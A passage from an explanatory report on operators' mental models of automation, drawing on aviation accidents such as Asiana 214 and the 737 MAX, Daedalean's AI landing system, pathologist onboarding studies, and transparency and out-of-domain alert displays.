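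Turning off both pilots' flight directors, which show steering guidance on the main displays, could also have saved the flight by accident. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed if both had been off at the same moment. The crew turned them off one at a time, so they were never both off at once. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the investigation, adds that the 777 manuals did not mention this reset. In the method's terms, the machine model contained a mode change that a pilot could not have learned from the manuals.

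Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator and former airline pilot, explains that pilots of older aircraft had to disengage the autothrottle whenever they wanted to adjust thrust briefly. HOLD removes that need. However, the 777's low-speed protection worked when the autothrottle was off but not in HOLD, so the Asiana crew had less protection than if they had switched the autothrottle off. Cox estimates in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* that the protection would probably have added thrust 20 seconds before impact if it had worked in HOLD.

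The pilot was not the only one who misunderstood this. FlightGlobal reported that the ground instructor who taught him had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times and still did not understand why. An FAA test pilot flying the 787, which has a similar autothrottle, did not understand the feature either. The head of training at a large 777 operator told investigators that crews probably did not generally know about it.

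Mode confusion was only part of the explanation. The probable cause in the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* also includes the mismanaged descent, the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed and the late go-around. Fatigue contributed, as did the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. A pilot with the same wrong idea about HOLD who had kept checking the airspeed would have landed normally. But a pilot who believes the system is controlling the speed has less reason to check, and the NTSB lists expectancy and reliance on automation among the reasons for the poor monitoring. The pilot's wrong mental model could therefore have both caused the error and made it harder to catch.

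### What pilots know about their automation

Two decades earlier, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had found similar gaps when they studied how pilots used the flight management system, the computer that plans and controls an airliner's path. They sent a survey to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so these shares could be too high.

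The pilots' descriptions of individual surprises are more informative than the ratings. In 28 reports, the system had changed mode without a command from the pilot. For example, a pilot may select a fixed rate of climb too steep for the aircraft to maintain its speed. The system then switches to a different mode to protect the speed, and the rate of climb can change dramatically. The protection is useful, but pilots said they found such changes hard to follow on their displays.

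Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator on a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but more than 14 showed deficiencies on each of seven less familiar tasks.

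One of those tasks was to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers towards take-off power, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disengage the autothrottle, or the levers will move forward again. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. A pilot at 40 knots could therefore wrongly assume that the levers will stay at idle, which is almost the reverse of the Asiana pilot's mistaken assumption that they would move.

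The researchers chose the tasks because earlier work had shown they were difficult, so the results do not measure how often pilots are confused on an ordinary flight. However, they show that skill at everyday tasks can hide large gaps in a pilot's mental model, so an airline that judged its crews on routine flights would have seen almost nothing wrong.

More recent data suggest that experience does not close these gaps by itself. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation did something unexpected, and analysed 178 of the questionnaires. For the easiest event, in which the aircraft flew through the line leading to the runway after a sharp turn, 83% of pilots gave explanations that were all acceptable. For the hardest, in which the aircraft failed to meet height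 restrictions during a computer-managed descent, only 21% did. Performance was unrelated to rank, flight hours or experience with automation, although captains had flown 10,854 hours on average and first officers 2,418.

Mauro and colleagues attribute the pattern to the scenarios' complexity. Pilots could reason about the easiest case from their own flying, because someone who turns too late by hand will also fly through the line. The descent depended on calculations inside the flight computer that have no equivalent in manual flight. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers ranked the scenarios by complexity themselves and used only five, and some pilots were explaining systems that their own aircraft may not have had.

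*What's it doing now?*, Randy Mumaw's (2000) presentation on Boeing's research into mode awareness, offers some reasons why thousands of hours make so little difference. Training for automated aircraft covered the basics and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. There they had no teacher, got little feedback about the system's state, and saw behaviour so complex that it could look inconsistent. Pilots ended up with a limited set of procedures and no framework for working out what the system would do in a new situation.

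### Where pilots look

A pilot with a good mental model can still miss a mode change if they don't look at the display, or look but don't take it in. Mumaw's presentation describes an experiment on this by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all flying the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded where they looked. Three times during the flight, the researchers changed what the mode display showed, twice for the pitch mode and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilots would notice. Afterwards, they tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation.

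In a study published in 2007, pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes that the system made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these problems partly to displays that show too little and partly to gaps in pilots' knowledge.

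The habit of watching speed and altitude first is reasonable, since they keep the aircraft safe, and it would have been enough to save Asiana 214. But speed and altitude show a wrong mode only after the aircraft has begun to respond to it, which may leave little time near the ground.

Eye movements are also an imperfect measure of awareness. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that a pilot may look at an indication without understanding it, or know something without having looked at it. The 2007 study is more convincing because it combined eye movements with pilots' actions and a knowledge test. Its sample of twenty pilots is too small to estimate how often crews across the industry miss mode changes, but it found in experienced crews the same problem that later appeared at San Francisco.

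### Knowledge, display, training or design

Accident reports often list several failures together, and asking which change would have prevented the accident helps to distinguish them. If the pilots lacked a fact about the system, the failure was one of knowledge. If they knew the fact but could not tell from the cockpit whether it applied, the display was at fault. If they knew what was happening but could not respond well under pressure, they needed better training. If the system is dangerous even for well-informed, attentive and practised crews, the design has to change. Asiana 214 involved all four to some extent. The NTSB called for simpler design and better training, and also asked the FAA to make Boeing improve the 777's documentation and courses on autothrottle modes.

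On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In alternate law, the computers no longer prevent a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The pilot flying raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

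A cockpit message showed this change of mode, and the other pilot read it aloud. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew never recognised the stall, even though the stall warning had sounded continuously for almost a minute. Later in the fall, the warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to treat as valid, and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall.

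The crew had more trouble understanding what the mode meant than knowing its name, with contradictory instruments and very little time. We cannot establish whether the pilot flying believed that the stall protection was still working, because nobody survived. The user model for Asiana 214 is better supported because it comes from interviews with the pilot.

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved a function that pilots' manuals did not mention, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In certain conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like the previous generation of 737. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, MCAS acted on false readings from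 a single sensor.

The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, and Indonesia's investigators listed the lack of guidance in manuals and training as a contributing factor. As Barshi and colleagues recount, a false stall warning began shaking the captain's control column as the aircraft took off, and several alerts about disagreeing instruments followed. The crew later retracted the flaps, a normal action that armed MCAS. MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down, and each time the captain brought it back up with a thumb switch. After 21 activations he handed control to the first officer, who did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

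Barshi and colleagues applied the formal method to one part of this system. On the 737, pulling back on the control column normally triggers a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the electric motor from moving the stabiliser nose-down. MCAS had to operate while a pilot was pulling back, so the designers made it disable that switch. Pulling back therefore stopped the motor if the autopilot had malfunctioned, but not if MCAS had. Pilots could not easily tell which system was moving the stabiliser, so they could not predict whether pulling back would work.

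The Lion Air crew would probably have had a better chance if they had known about MCAS. They might have left the flaps extended, which would have kept MCAS inactive, or switched off the electric motor. But the Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had reviewed the procedure for disabling it, and they still crashed. That knowledge was not enough when they had to diagnose the fault amid alarms at low altitude.

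MCAS could repeatedly push the MAX's nose down because of one bad sensor, which was hazardous whatever the pilots knew. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once per event. These changes protect even crews who have never heard of MCAS. Barshi and colleagues suggest that making the system's behaviour visible, or educating crews about it, could also have closed the gap they found with their model. Both would be worthwhile additions to the redesign, but without it, crews would still have had to recover the aircraft when MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down.

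### When there is no mode change to notice

In each of these accidents, a distinct event changed how the automation behaved. The autothrottle entered HOLD, the flight controls entered alternate law, and the flaps came up. Engineers can include such events in a machine model and design an announcement for each. The conflict tool in the storm may have no such event to announce, because it stays in its usual mode while its predictions get worse, perhaps slowly at first.

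Suppose the tool's error rate rises from 1% to 5% as the storm builds, and the controller recognises every bad proposal. The chance that 20 proposals in a row are all good is about 82% at a 1% error rate (0.99 to the power of 20) and still about 36% at 5%. A run of 20 good proposals is therefore only weak evidence that the tool is still working normally. By the time the error rate reaches 30%, such a run is almost impossible, but the controller will already have received several bad proposals. The calculation treats errors as independent. In a real storm they would probably cluster, which could make the problem either easier to spot or more sudden.

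The formal method is also harder to apply here. *S*(*m*) had a yes-or-no answer in each mode of the 777, but the most important property of the conflict tool, how reliable its advice is in the present traffic and weather, is a matter of degree. Engineers could create an artificial mode change by switching on an alert whenever conditions leave the operational design domain. That would give the controller something to notice, although the tool may be hardly more reliable just inside the boundary than just outside it.

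Learned components will usually be part of ordinary software that still has modes, so operators may face mode confusion and unnoticed deterioration at the same time. A controller could be wrong about whether the tool is favouring short detours or few instructions, and also fail to notice that its predictions are getting worse. The difference from older automation is also one of degree. Asiana 214 lost speed gradually, and this became dangerous because the autothrottle did not respond.

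Mohrmann (2026) worries in *Solving the brittleness problem* that AI could make cockpits harder to understand just as crews are losing the ability to cope when they don't understand what is happening. He argues that reliable systems and an emphasis on following procedures have made crew and automation together brittle in situations that no procedure covers. He supports this with earlier research and seven airline accidents. The concern is reasonable, but accidents selected to illustrate a theory can't show how common the problem is or whether it is growing.

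The same limitation applies to any of these accident reports as evidence about AI. The 777 entered service in 1995 and had no fatal accident before Asiana 214, although many of its pilots apparently misunderstood the autothrottle. Most of them must have noticed the low speed in time or never encountered the dangerous combination of inputs. Accident reports leave those flights out, so they cannot provide a rate of mode confusion even for the 777, let alone for a learned system that fails in other ways. They do establish that trained, experienced crews can misunderstand automation that is working as its designers intended.

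An accident involving a learned system would also be harder to investigate. To explain a bad proposal from the conflict tool, investigators would need the exact version of the model and a recording of its inputs. Even after reproducing the error, they might not find the kind of written rule that explained Asiana 214's falling speed.

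## What do operators need to know about an AI system's design and training data?

A manual for a learned system can describe what the system is for, what examples it learned from and where its developers have seen it fail, but it usually can't give the operator a rule like the one behind HOLD on the Asiana flight. Many facts about an AI system don't help an operator, because a fact helps only if it leads to a different action, such as cross-checking an instrument earlier or leaving the system off.

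EASA's 2024 concept paper includes a good test case, the Visual Landing System. The Zurich company Daedalean built this prototype for general aviation, which is mostly private flying in small aircraft. One neural network finds runways in images from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft, the pilot selects one, and a second network measures its outline. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position and how far it is from the correct glidepath. The pilot sees the result on a display and does all the flying, so EASA classifies the system as Level 1.

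*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes Daedalean's year-long project with the FAA, including two test flights in Florida in March 2021. The prototype was still in development, so its failures are weak evidence of how a finished product would perform. But the paper openly describes the training data and the test flights, so readers can trace a gap in the data to its effects in the cockpit. The table lists seven kinds of knowledge operators need. The actions in the last column are suggestions, not Daedalean's instructions.

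| What to know | In the landing system | What the pilot could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Guidance from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway | Stop using it about 1,800 feet before the runway |
| Inputs | One camera, plus a database of runway widths and slopes | Keep looking out for traffic, and compare the displayed height with the altimeter |
| Operational design domain | Daylight, visibility of at least 4 km, a hard runway with clear markings | Decide before the approach whether to use it at all |
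| Thin training data | Gaps for poor weather, desert and runways wider than 50 metres | Expect less of it there and cross-check sooner |
| Typical errors | Confusion between parallel runways, missed runways at dusk | Confirm which runway it is tracking |
| Meaning of the confidence value | How far off the estimate may be, judging from the image | Ignore the guidance when the range is wide, without treating a narrow range as proof |
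| Changes in an update | A retrained network, a new database or a new alert threshold | Try it first on a familiar runway in good weather |

### Purpose and inputs

A statement of a system's purpose must be specific to be useful. In *Enough Fluff*, a critique of how people talk about automation, FAA specialist Kaliardos (2022) points out that the agency does not accept "situation awareness" alone as the intended function of a cockpit display. The manufacturer has to say what the pilot should be aware of and for which decision. For the TCAS traffic display, the intended function includes helping pilots spot other aircraft through the window and preparing them for a possible manoeuvre.

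Pilots using the landing system need to know where its intended use ends. Daedalean's engineers specified guidance only as far as 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, but on the test flights the prototype kept showing it down to touchdown, so a pilot could not have worked out the limit from the display.

Knowing the inputs helps in a less obvious way. A runway of width *W* at distance *D* fills an angle of roughly *W*/*D* in the camera's picture, so a wide runway far away can look the same as a narrow one close by. To tell them apart, the software looks up the runway's width in a database. If the database gives the width as *W*′, then:

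estimated distance = *D* × *W*′/*W*

The same factor applies to height. Suppose a runway is 32 metres wide but the database lists it as 30. The system then underestimates both distance and height by about 6%, so an aircraft at 500 feet appears to be at about 470. The angle down to the runway stays correct because the two errors cancel. On one approach during the second test flight, the system slightly underestimated distance and height while the glidepath angle stayed accurate. Balduzzi and colleagues traced the error to a slightly incorrect runway width in the database.

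The display draws the detected edges of the runway over the camera image. EASA calls this a "powerful explanation of the quality of the output", since the guidance will be accurate if the corners are in the right place. Balduzzi and colleagues add that the database must also be correct, a condition EASA's summary omits. When the database is wrong, the outline can fit the runway perfectly while the height is wrong. A pilot told only to check the outline would then be reassured, while one who also knows that the runway width comes from the database would have a reason to check the altimeter.

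EASA's breakdown of the system's functions includes finding the runway, guiding the aircraft and monitoring the system's own health, but not detecting a vehicle or another aircraft on the runway. Pilots may expect this limitation in a radio-based landing aid, which has no camera. But when a system shows them a camera picture and recognises objects in it, they could easily assume that it also detects vehicles and aircraft on the runway.

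### From gaps in the training images to limits and cues

Daedalean trained and checked the second network on more than 200,000 real images with hand-marked runways and more than 30,000 computer-generated ones. The engineers varied features of the training images, such as brightness, to produce about 100 million training samples. The real images came from only 14 airports in Europe and the United States. The camera took six pictures a second, so a 90-second approach contributed about 540 images that differed little from one to the next. About 40 approaches in Florida supplied about 20,000 images. For a pilot, the number of airports and approaches is a better guide to the system's experience than the number of images.

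The engineers then sorted the images by flying conditions and looked for gaps. They concluded they needed more images of unfavourable weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 metres. They also had few images of approaches that were both steep and far off to one side, partly because such approaches are dangerous to fly.

Until developers fill a gap, they can turn it into an operating limit. The pilot then needs a cue that the limit is near or that the system is performing poorly, and a backup to rely on.

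| Gap or difficulty | Operating limit | Cue | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | Sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon | The system picks up the runway later than usual | Land by eye |
| Poor weather | Visibility of at least 4 km | The outline jumps or disappears | Go around if the runway is not clearly in sight |
| Runways wider than 50 metres | Leave the system off | The width on the airport chart | Land by eye |
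| Desert surroundings | Use only with constant cross-checks | The outline does not fit the runway's edges | Land by eye |

Daedalean set the limits for light and visibility. The other two limits are illustrations, since the engineers planned to collect more images and did not exclude those runways. Landing by eye is a realistic fallback because the system is meant for daylight and good visibility. If an airline wanted similar guidance for landing in fog, the fallback would have to be another instrument or another airport.

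The second test flight shows why the light limit and its cue both matter. The aircraft took off shortly before sunset and made a series of approaches as it got dark. On these approaches, the system detected the runway later and later, though still more than one nautical mile out. On the final landing, well outside the light limit, it did not detect the runway. FAA pilots reported that they could still see a runway the system had missed. The camera had a fixed aperture and a short maximum exposure, so its images were darker than what the pilots saw.

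A pilot who judges the light by eye will therefore tend to overestimate what the system can detect. The formal limit of 5 degrees doesn't help much, because nobody measures the sun's elevation on final approach. In Florida in March, the sun takes about 25 minutes to sink the last 5 degrees, so "do not use within half an hour of sunset" would be a much better instruction there. At high latitudes, where the sun sinks more slowly, the margin would have to be longer.

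### Where knowledge of the data misleads

Operators can't predict where a system will fail just by knowing what its training data covered. None of the training images came from Vero Beach, an airport with parallel runways. On one of these runways the system performed well, even with severe sun glare and deliberately sharp turns. On the other it worked on two approaches but gave no guidance on two more, because it had detected several runways and could not identify the correct one. The parallel runway seems to have caused more trouble than the airport's absence from the training data.

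On average, the second network did do worse on unfamiliar runways. In tests on stored images, its errors varied more on runways it had never seen and tended to lean to one side, which Balduzzi and colleagues took as a sign that it had memorised features of the runways in its training data. Pilots therefore have good reason to be cautious at a new runway, but they can't reliably predict from its newness what will happen on a particular approach. On one flight between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway, which the pilot could not have anticipated from a table of runway widths and weather.

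Training images also can't cover every combination of conditions. In one check, the engineers divided the range of possible aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes, which corresponds to ten intervals for each of three measurements, and found images in about 70% of them. Dividing all six measurements of position and orientation the same way would give a million boxes, and 200,000 images could fill at most a fifth of them. Weather, season and type of runway would multiply the number again. Many of the empty boxes don't matter because aircraft rarely go there, but a pilot who knows that the training data covered low sun and water beside the runway still can't assume that it covered the two together.

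Someone also has to work out how a gap in the training data would affect the aircraft. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored report from July, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study a hypothetical system that uses cameras to help steer an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. They argue that analysing the AI model alone is not enough, and that a safety case has to connect properties such as the model's accuracy and training data to hazards for the whole system. Their purpose is certification, but pilots need the same connection. A warning that the training data included few images of wide runways becomes useful once the developers can add whether the height reading will be too high or too low, and by roughly how much.

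### What a confidence value covers

The landing system attaches a range to each estimate, such as a height of 500 feet, plus or minus 20. If the 20 feet is one standard deviation and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the true height should lie between 480 and 520 feet about two thirds of the time. It should fall outside that range on about one approach in three, which a pilot who reads the range as a guarantee won't expect.

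The range combines two kinds of uncertainty. The image may be hard to read because the runway is far away or hazy, which each network estimates. The image may also be unlike those in the training data. To detect this, Daedalean ran four versions of the second network, each trained from different random starting settings, and measured how much they disagreed. A hazy runway often becomes clearer as the aircraft gets closer, so the pilot can wait a little before giving up on the guidance. Getting closer probably won't help if the kind of runway is unfamiliar.

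All four versions learned from the same images, so they could all make the same mistake. Balduzzi and colleagues say a full safety assessment would have to study this possibility. The range describes errors in reading the image, so it may not widen if the database contains the wrong runway width. When the engineers compared the ranges with the actual errors, they found the ranges were generally too wide. This is safer than ranges that are too narrow, but pilots who keep seeing wide ranges on good guidance may learn to ignore them.

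According to EASA, the system switches its outputs off when it detects an image unlike the training data or when its uncertainty is high. The separate monitor for unfamiliar images was not ready for the test flights, so a finished version might not have made the error with the river. Developers still have to choose the threshold for switching off. A low threshold removes good guidance on many ordinary approaches, while a high one leaves some bad guidance on the screen. Pilots don't need to know the exact number, but they do need to know whether it was set low or high. If developers set it high to avoid nuisance shut-offs, the absence of a warning gives less assurance that the guidance is correct.

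### After an update

The landing system was trained before deployment and does not learn in use, so its behaviour changes only when the developers issue an update. Experiments by Bansal and colleagues showed that an updated version can be more accurate overall and still make errors in cases the old version got right.

Pilots can't act on an update note that reads only "improved performance." An update to the runway database could change the displayed height and distance at particular airports, so the pilot would compare those with other instruments. If the threshold for switching the guidance off were raised, the pilot could take less reassurance from its staying on at any airport. After retraining on desert images, the network might behave differently even on runways the pilot knows well. The pilot could sensibly fly the first few approaches in easy conditions, though, as with the conflict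 tool, a short run of good results would prove little. Developers can run thousands of stored approaches through both versions, so they are much better placed than pilots to find and list the changes.

### What happened when doctors got this information

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of briefing in *Hello AI*. They interviewed 21 pathologists, who examine tissue for signs of disease, before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted the reasons for each prediction, but they also asked at the outset about the system's strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and whether it leaned towards severe or mild diagnoses. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. The parallel with aviation is loose, since a pathologist can usually put a slide aside and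 come back to it.

*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up with the finished tool, in which 20 pathologists received slides before they started. The slides covered the amount and type of training data, who had labelled it, what information the AI used and where it did well or badly. General pathologists sometimes grade the mildest cancers one step too high, and the AI was better at telling these two grades apart. The slides therefore included advice that a pathologist torn between them should think again if the AI chose the milder one.

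The 20 pathologists graded biopsies with and without the AI over eight weeks, and 17 of them answered questions at the end. With the AI's help, the nine who mentioned the advice graded 78% of cases correctly, against 72% for the eight who did not. Without the AI, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that the first group was not simply more skilled. But its members may have been more attentive or keener on the tool, and the researchers made the comparison only after seeing the answers. All 20 had received the slides, so the study can't show what effect the briefing as a whole had.

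The study is more informative about which kinds of information people used. Standard accuracy measures did not help the pathologists decide when to rely on the AI, because they didn't know how often they made the same errors themselves. Several called the tactical advice the most useful part of the briefing. One engineer had answered "images and metadata" when asked to describe the model's inputs. The team got better answers when it instead asked which inputs a doctor would normally consider but the AI lacked. The same question would suit the engineers of the conflict tool in the storm, who might then mention that it has no data on pilots' requests to deviate.

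Cai and colleagues also found that the developers could not supply everything the pathologists asked for. Nobody had labelled the images by features such as crushed tissue, so at first the team could not calculate how well the AI handled images with those features. Knowledge of the AI's odd errors was spread among engineers who had worked on different parts of it. The team eventually labelled more images, which improved both the model and the briefing. An airline that asks a manufacturer for a list of an AI system's weaknesses may find that nobody has compiled one.

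More information also had drawbacks. One pathologist said it was hard to absorb the slides without seeing the tool in use, and nearly half the group did not mention the main advice despite weekly reminders. Others said they trusted the AI more because they knew how well it agreed with specialists. That trust may have been justified, but the study did not test whether it was equally strong when the AI was wrong. A pilot who reads that a landing system learned from 100 million samples could be similarly impressed, without realising that most of them were altered copies of pictures from 14 airports.

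Later studies suggest such briefings are still far from routine. In interviews for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), people who used machine-learning tools at work did not know what data the developers had used. Their greatest difficulty was deciding how far to trust the tools. They had not heard of explanations that trace an output to particular training examples, and mainly wanted ones that would help them work better with the system. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah interviewed 12 health professionals and four students for *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI* (2024), and wrote that researchers still understood too little about how to introduce AI to people without a technical background.

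In US air traffic control, the people who design and buy AI tools will largely decide what controllers learn about them. The FAA has sponsored guidance for these designers and buyers. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with the design of decision support tools for air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance. According to TRB's public record of the project, *Human Factors Guidance for the Design, Implementation and Evaluation of AI/ML*, the guidance is meant to give practical advice on roles, functions and interface features. The intended readers also include human-factors specialists and programme managers but not controllers, who would benefit only through what those readers decide to build and explain.

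### How much of the inner workings?

Kaliardos argues that operators need only "operationally relevant" information, meaning information that supports their task. This rarely includes how the algorithm works. People who dictate to a phone, for example, care how fast and accurate it is but don't need to know whether it uses AI. He says the reasons behind a recommendation can be relevant to the person who has to accept or reject it, but some machine-learning systems can't supply them. His approach has practical advantages because developers can test a short list of limits and cues, and crews can remember it under pressure.

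A list of known failures leaves out those nobody has found yet, but an operator who understands a little about how the system works may be able to anticipate others. The pathologists' AI sometimes labelled half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do. The researchers found it most effective to explain that the AI had learned to match visual patterns without any knowledge of biology, and to give one or two examples of strange errors. Some pathologists said that explanations of the AI's limits and quirks made such errors less startling.

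Some details of the landing system's inner workings would help a pilot in flight, and others would not. Its dependence on a stored runway width takes one sentence to explain and lets a pilot predict an error, including its direction, at any airport where the database is wrong. A less useful detail is which parts of an image the second network relied on. To find out, the engineers blurred one small area at a time and measured how much the estimated position changed. The network relied mostly on the runway's edges and corners and on the horizon, but at one Swiss airfield it relied more on the surroundings as the aircraft came closer. Engineers should investigate that, because a network that depends on the surroundings may fail when they change. A pilot who knew about it could not tell which changes would matter, and might invent a theory that made things worse.

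So the distinction between inner workings and operational information is less helpful than it sounds. Kaliardos's own criterion would allow the runway width in the manual, since it supports a decision the pilot has to make. The remaining disagreement is whether a simple account of the mechanism helps people with failures that are not on the list. The pathologist study didn't test this, because every participant received the same briefing. A better experiment would give one group of pilots only the limits and cues, give another group the mechanism as well, and then test both on an error that neither briefing mentioned.

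## Which displays and design features reveal the system's state and limits?

A display can supplement a briefing by showing the system's current condition, but every addition to a screen also competes for attention. Woroch and Zingale (2019) point out in their handbook for the FAA, *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook*, that decision support tools are typically not completely accurate or reliable, and that a poorly designed one can distract controllers or add to their workload.

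The conflict tool could show six kinds of information about itself. The examples are illustrations.

| Information | Example on the controller's screen | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Active mode and next change | "Shortest detour", changing to "fewest instructions" in 4 minutes | Misreading why the advice has changed |
| Current goal | Aiming for 7 nautical miles between the aircraft | Accepting a margin the controller finds too small |
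| Reasons | The predicted paths behind the proposal | Missing that a pilot has already left one of those paths |
| Confidence | Closest distance between 5 and 9 nautical miles | Treating a rough estimate as exact |
| Input health | Weather data 12 minutes old | Relying on stale data |
| Closeness to the edge of the ODD | Wind 85 knots, limit 100 | Being surprised when the tool reaches its limit |

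A mode label helps only if the operator can work out what it means for the task. On the Asiana flight, HOLD became dangerous once the autopilot stopped controlling speed. A display that read "speed: pilot" would have shown directly that the pilot had to control speed, whatever combination of modes had led to this.

The display needs one indicator for the health of the inputs and another for how close the system is to the edge of its operational design domain (ODD). In the storm, the radar and weather data could be fresh and correct while the traffic was unlike anything in the training data. A single green light marked "system normal" could lead the controller to assume that both were fine.

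### Alerts for unfamiliar conditions

The simplest out-of-domain monitor compares measured conditions with the limits in the ODD and raises an alert when a condition, such as wind speed, exceeds its limit. It cannot detect an unusual situation that nobody listed. To detect those, engineers can add a statistical monitor, like the one designed for the landing system, that scores how unfamiliar each new input is. They run ordinary cases through the monitor and use the resulting scores to choose a threshold above which an input triggers an alert.

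The scores of familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Suppose 1,000 of the tool's 100,000 proposals come in unfamiliar conditions. The detection rates here are hypothetical.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar cases flagged | Unfamiliar cases missed | Ordinary cases flagged | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |
| High | 700 | 300 | 495 | 59% |

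The low threshold flags only 5% of ordinary cases, but ordinary cases are so common that five in six alerts are false. Controllers would probably learn to ignore the alerts. Engineers could require three flagged proposals in a row before the alert sounds. If false flags were independent, three ordinary proposals in a row would trigger the alert about once in 8,000 times, while the first three proposals of a storm would trigger it 86% of the time. In practice, though, false flags are likely to cluster, and the rule would delay the alert by at least three proposals.

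A genuine alert also doesn't mean that the proposal is wrong. In the earlier illustration, 30% of the tool's proposals in storms were wrong, so most of the flagged ones would still be good. In an experiment on icing, McGuirl and Sarter gave some pilots a graph of the system's confidence in its current advice. According to *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, these pilots made more accurate decisions than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. However, a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct. That may be acceptable for a controller with time to work unaided, but it is a poor rule when the operator has no better source of information.

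People may also fail to act on an indicator they can plainly see. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants looked for potholes with a drone and could use its automatic inspection or do the work themselves. When the weather turned bad, a reliability indicator showed that the automatic inspection had become much worse. Participants who had only this indicator kept using the automation about as often as before, although they would have done better by hand. Other groups received an extra cue when they seemed to trust the drone too much. In the bad weather, the group with a verbal cue told potholes apart significantly better than the group without cues, though the groups did not differ statistically in overall accuracy. The study offers modest evidence that an active alert works better than a passive indicator, but its task was much simpler than air traffic control.

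### Do reasons and confidence help people catch errors?

Researchers have more often tested displays of a system's goals, reasons and predictions, an approach they call transparency. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covers 17 experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Nine measured situation awareness, which transparency improved in some cases and did not affect in others. Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload. Performance improved more often than it declined, but not on every task. Two experiments concerned civil aviation, and 12 relied on students or other people with no experience of the job.

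The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. In one experiment, transparency improved participants' scores on a test of what they knew about the situation, but not their ratings of their own awareness.

In Skraaning and Jamieson's first two experiments with licensed nuclear operators, the displays showed the automation's activity beside the relevant plant component, sometimes with spoken messages. Operators reported less workload, responded faster and detected more problems. In the third experiment, a single system ran the whole plant's start-up, and separate screens showed its activities. Operators with those screens noticed fewer deviations in the plant and did fewer checks. This experiment also used a different kind of automation, so the separate screens may not be the cause. Still, the results are a reason to put the age of the weather data beside the proposed route and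 not on a status page.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) directly measured whether people reject more bad advice when they can see the reasons for it. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A tool called the Recommender suggested one and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, a basic display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, graphs also showed how it had calculated each vehicle's score and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

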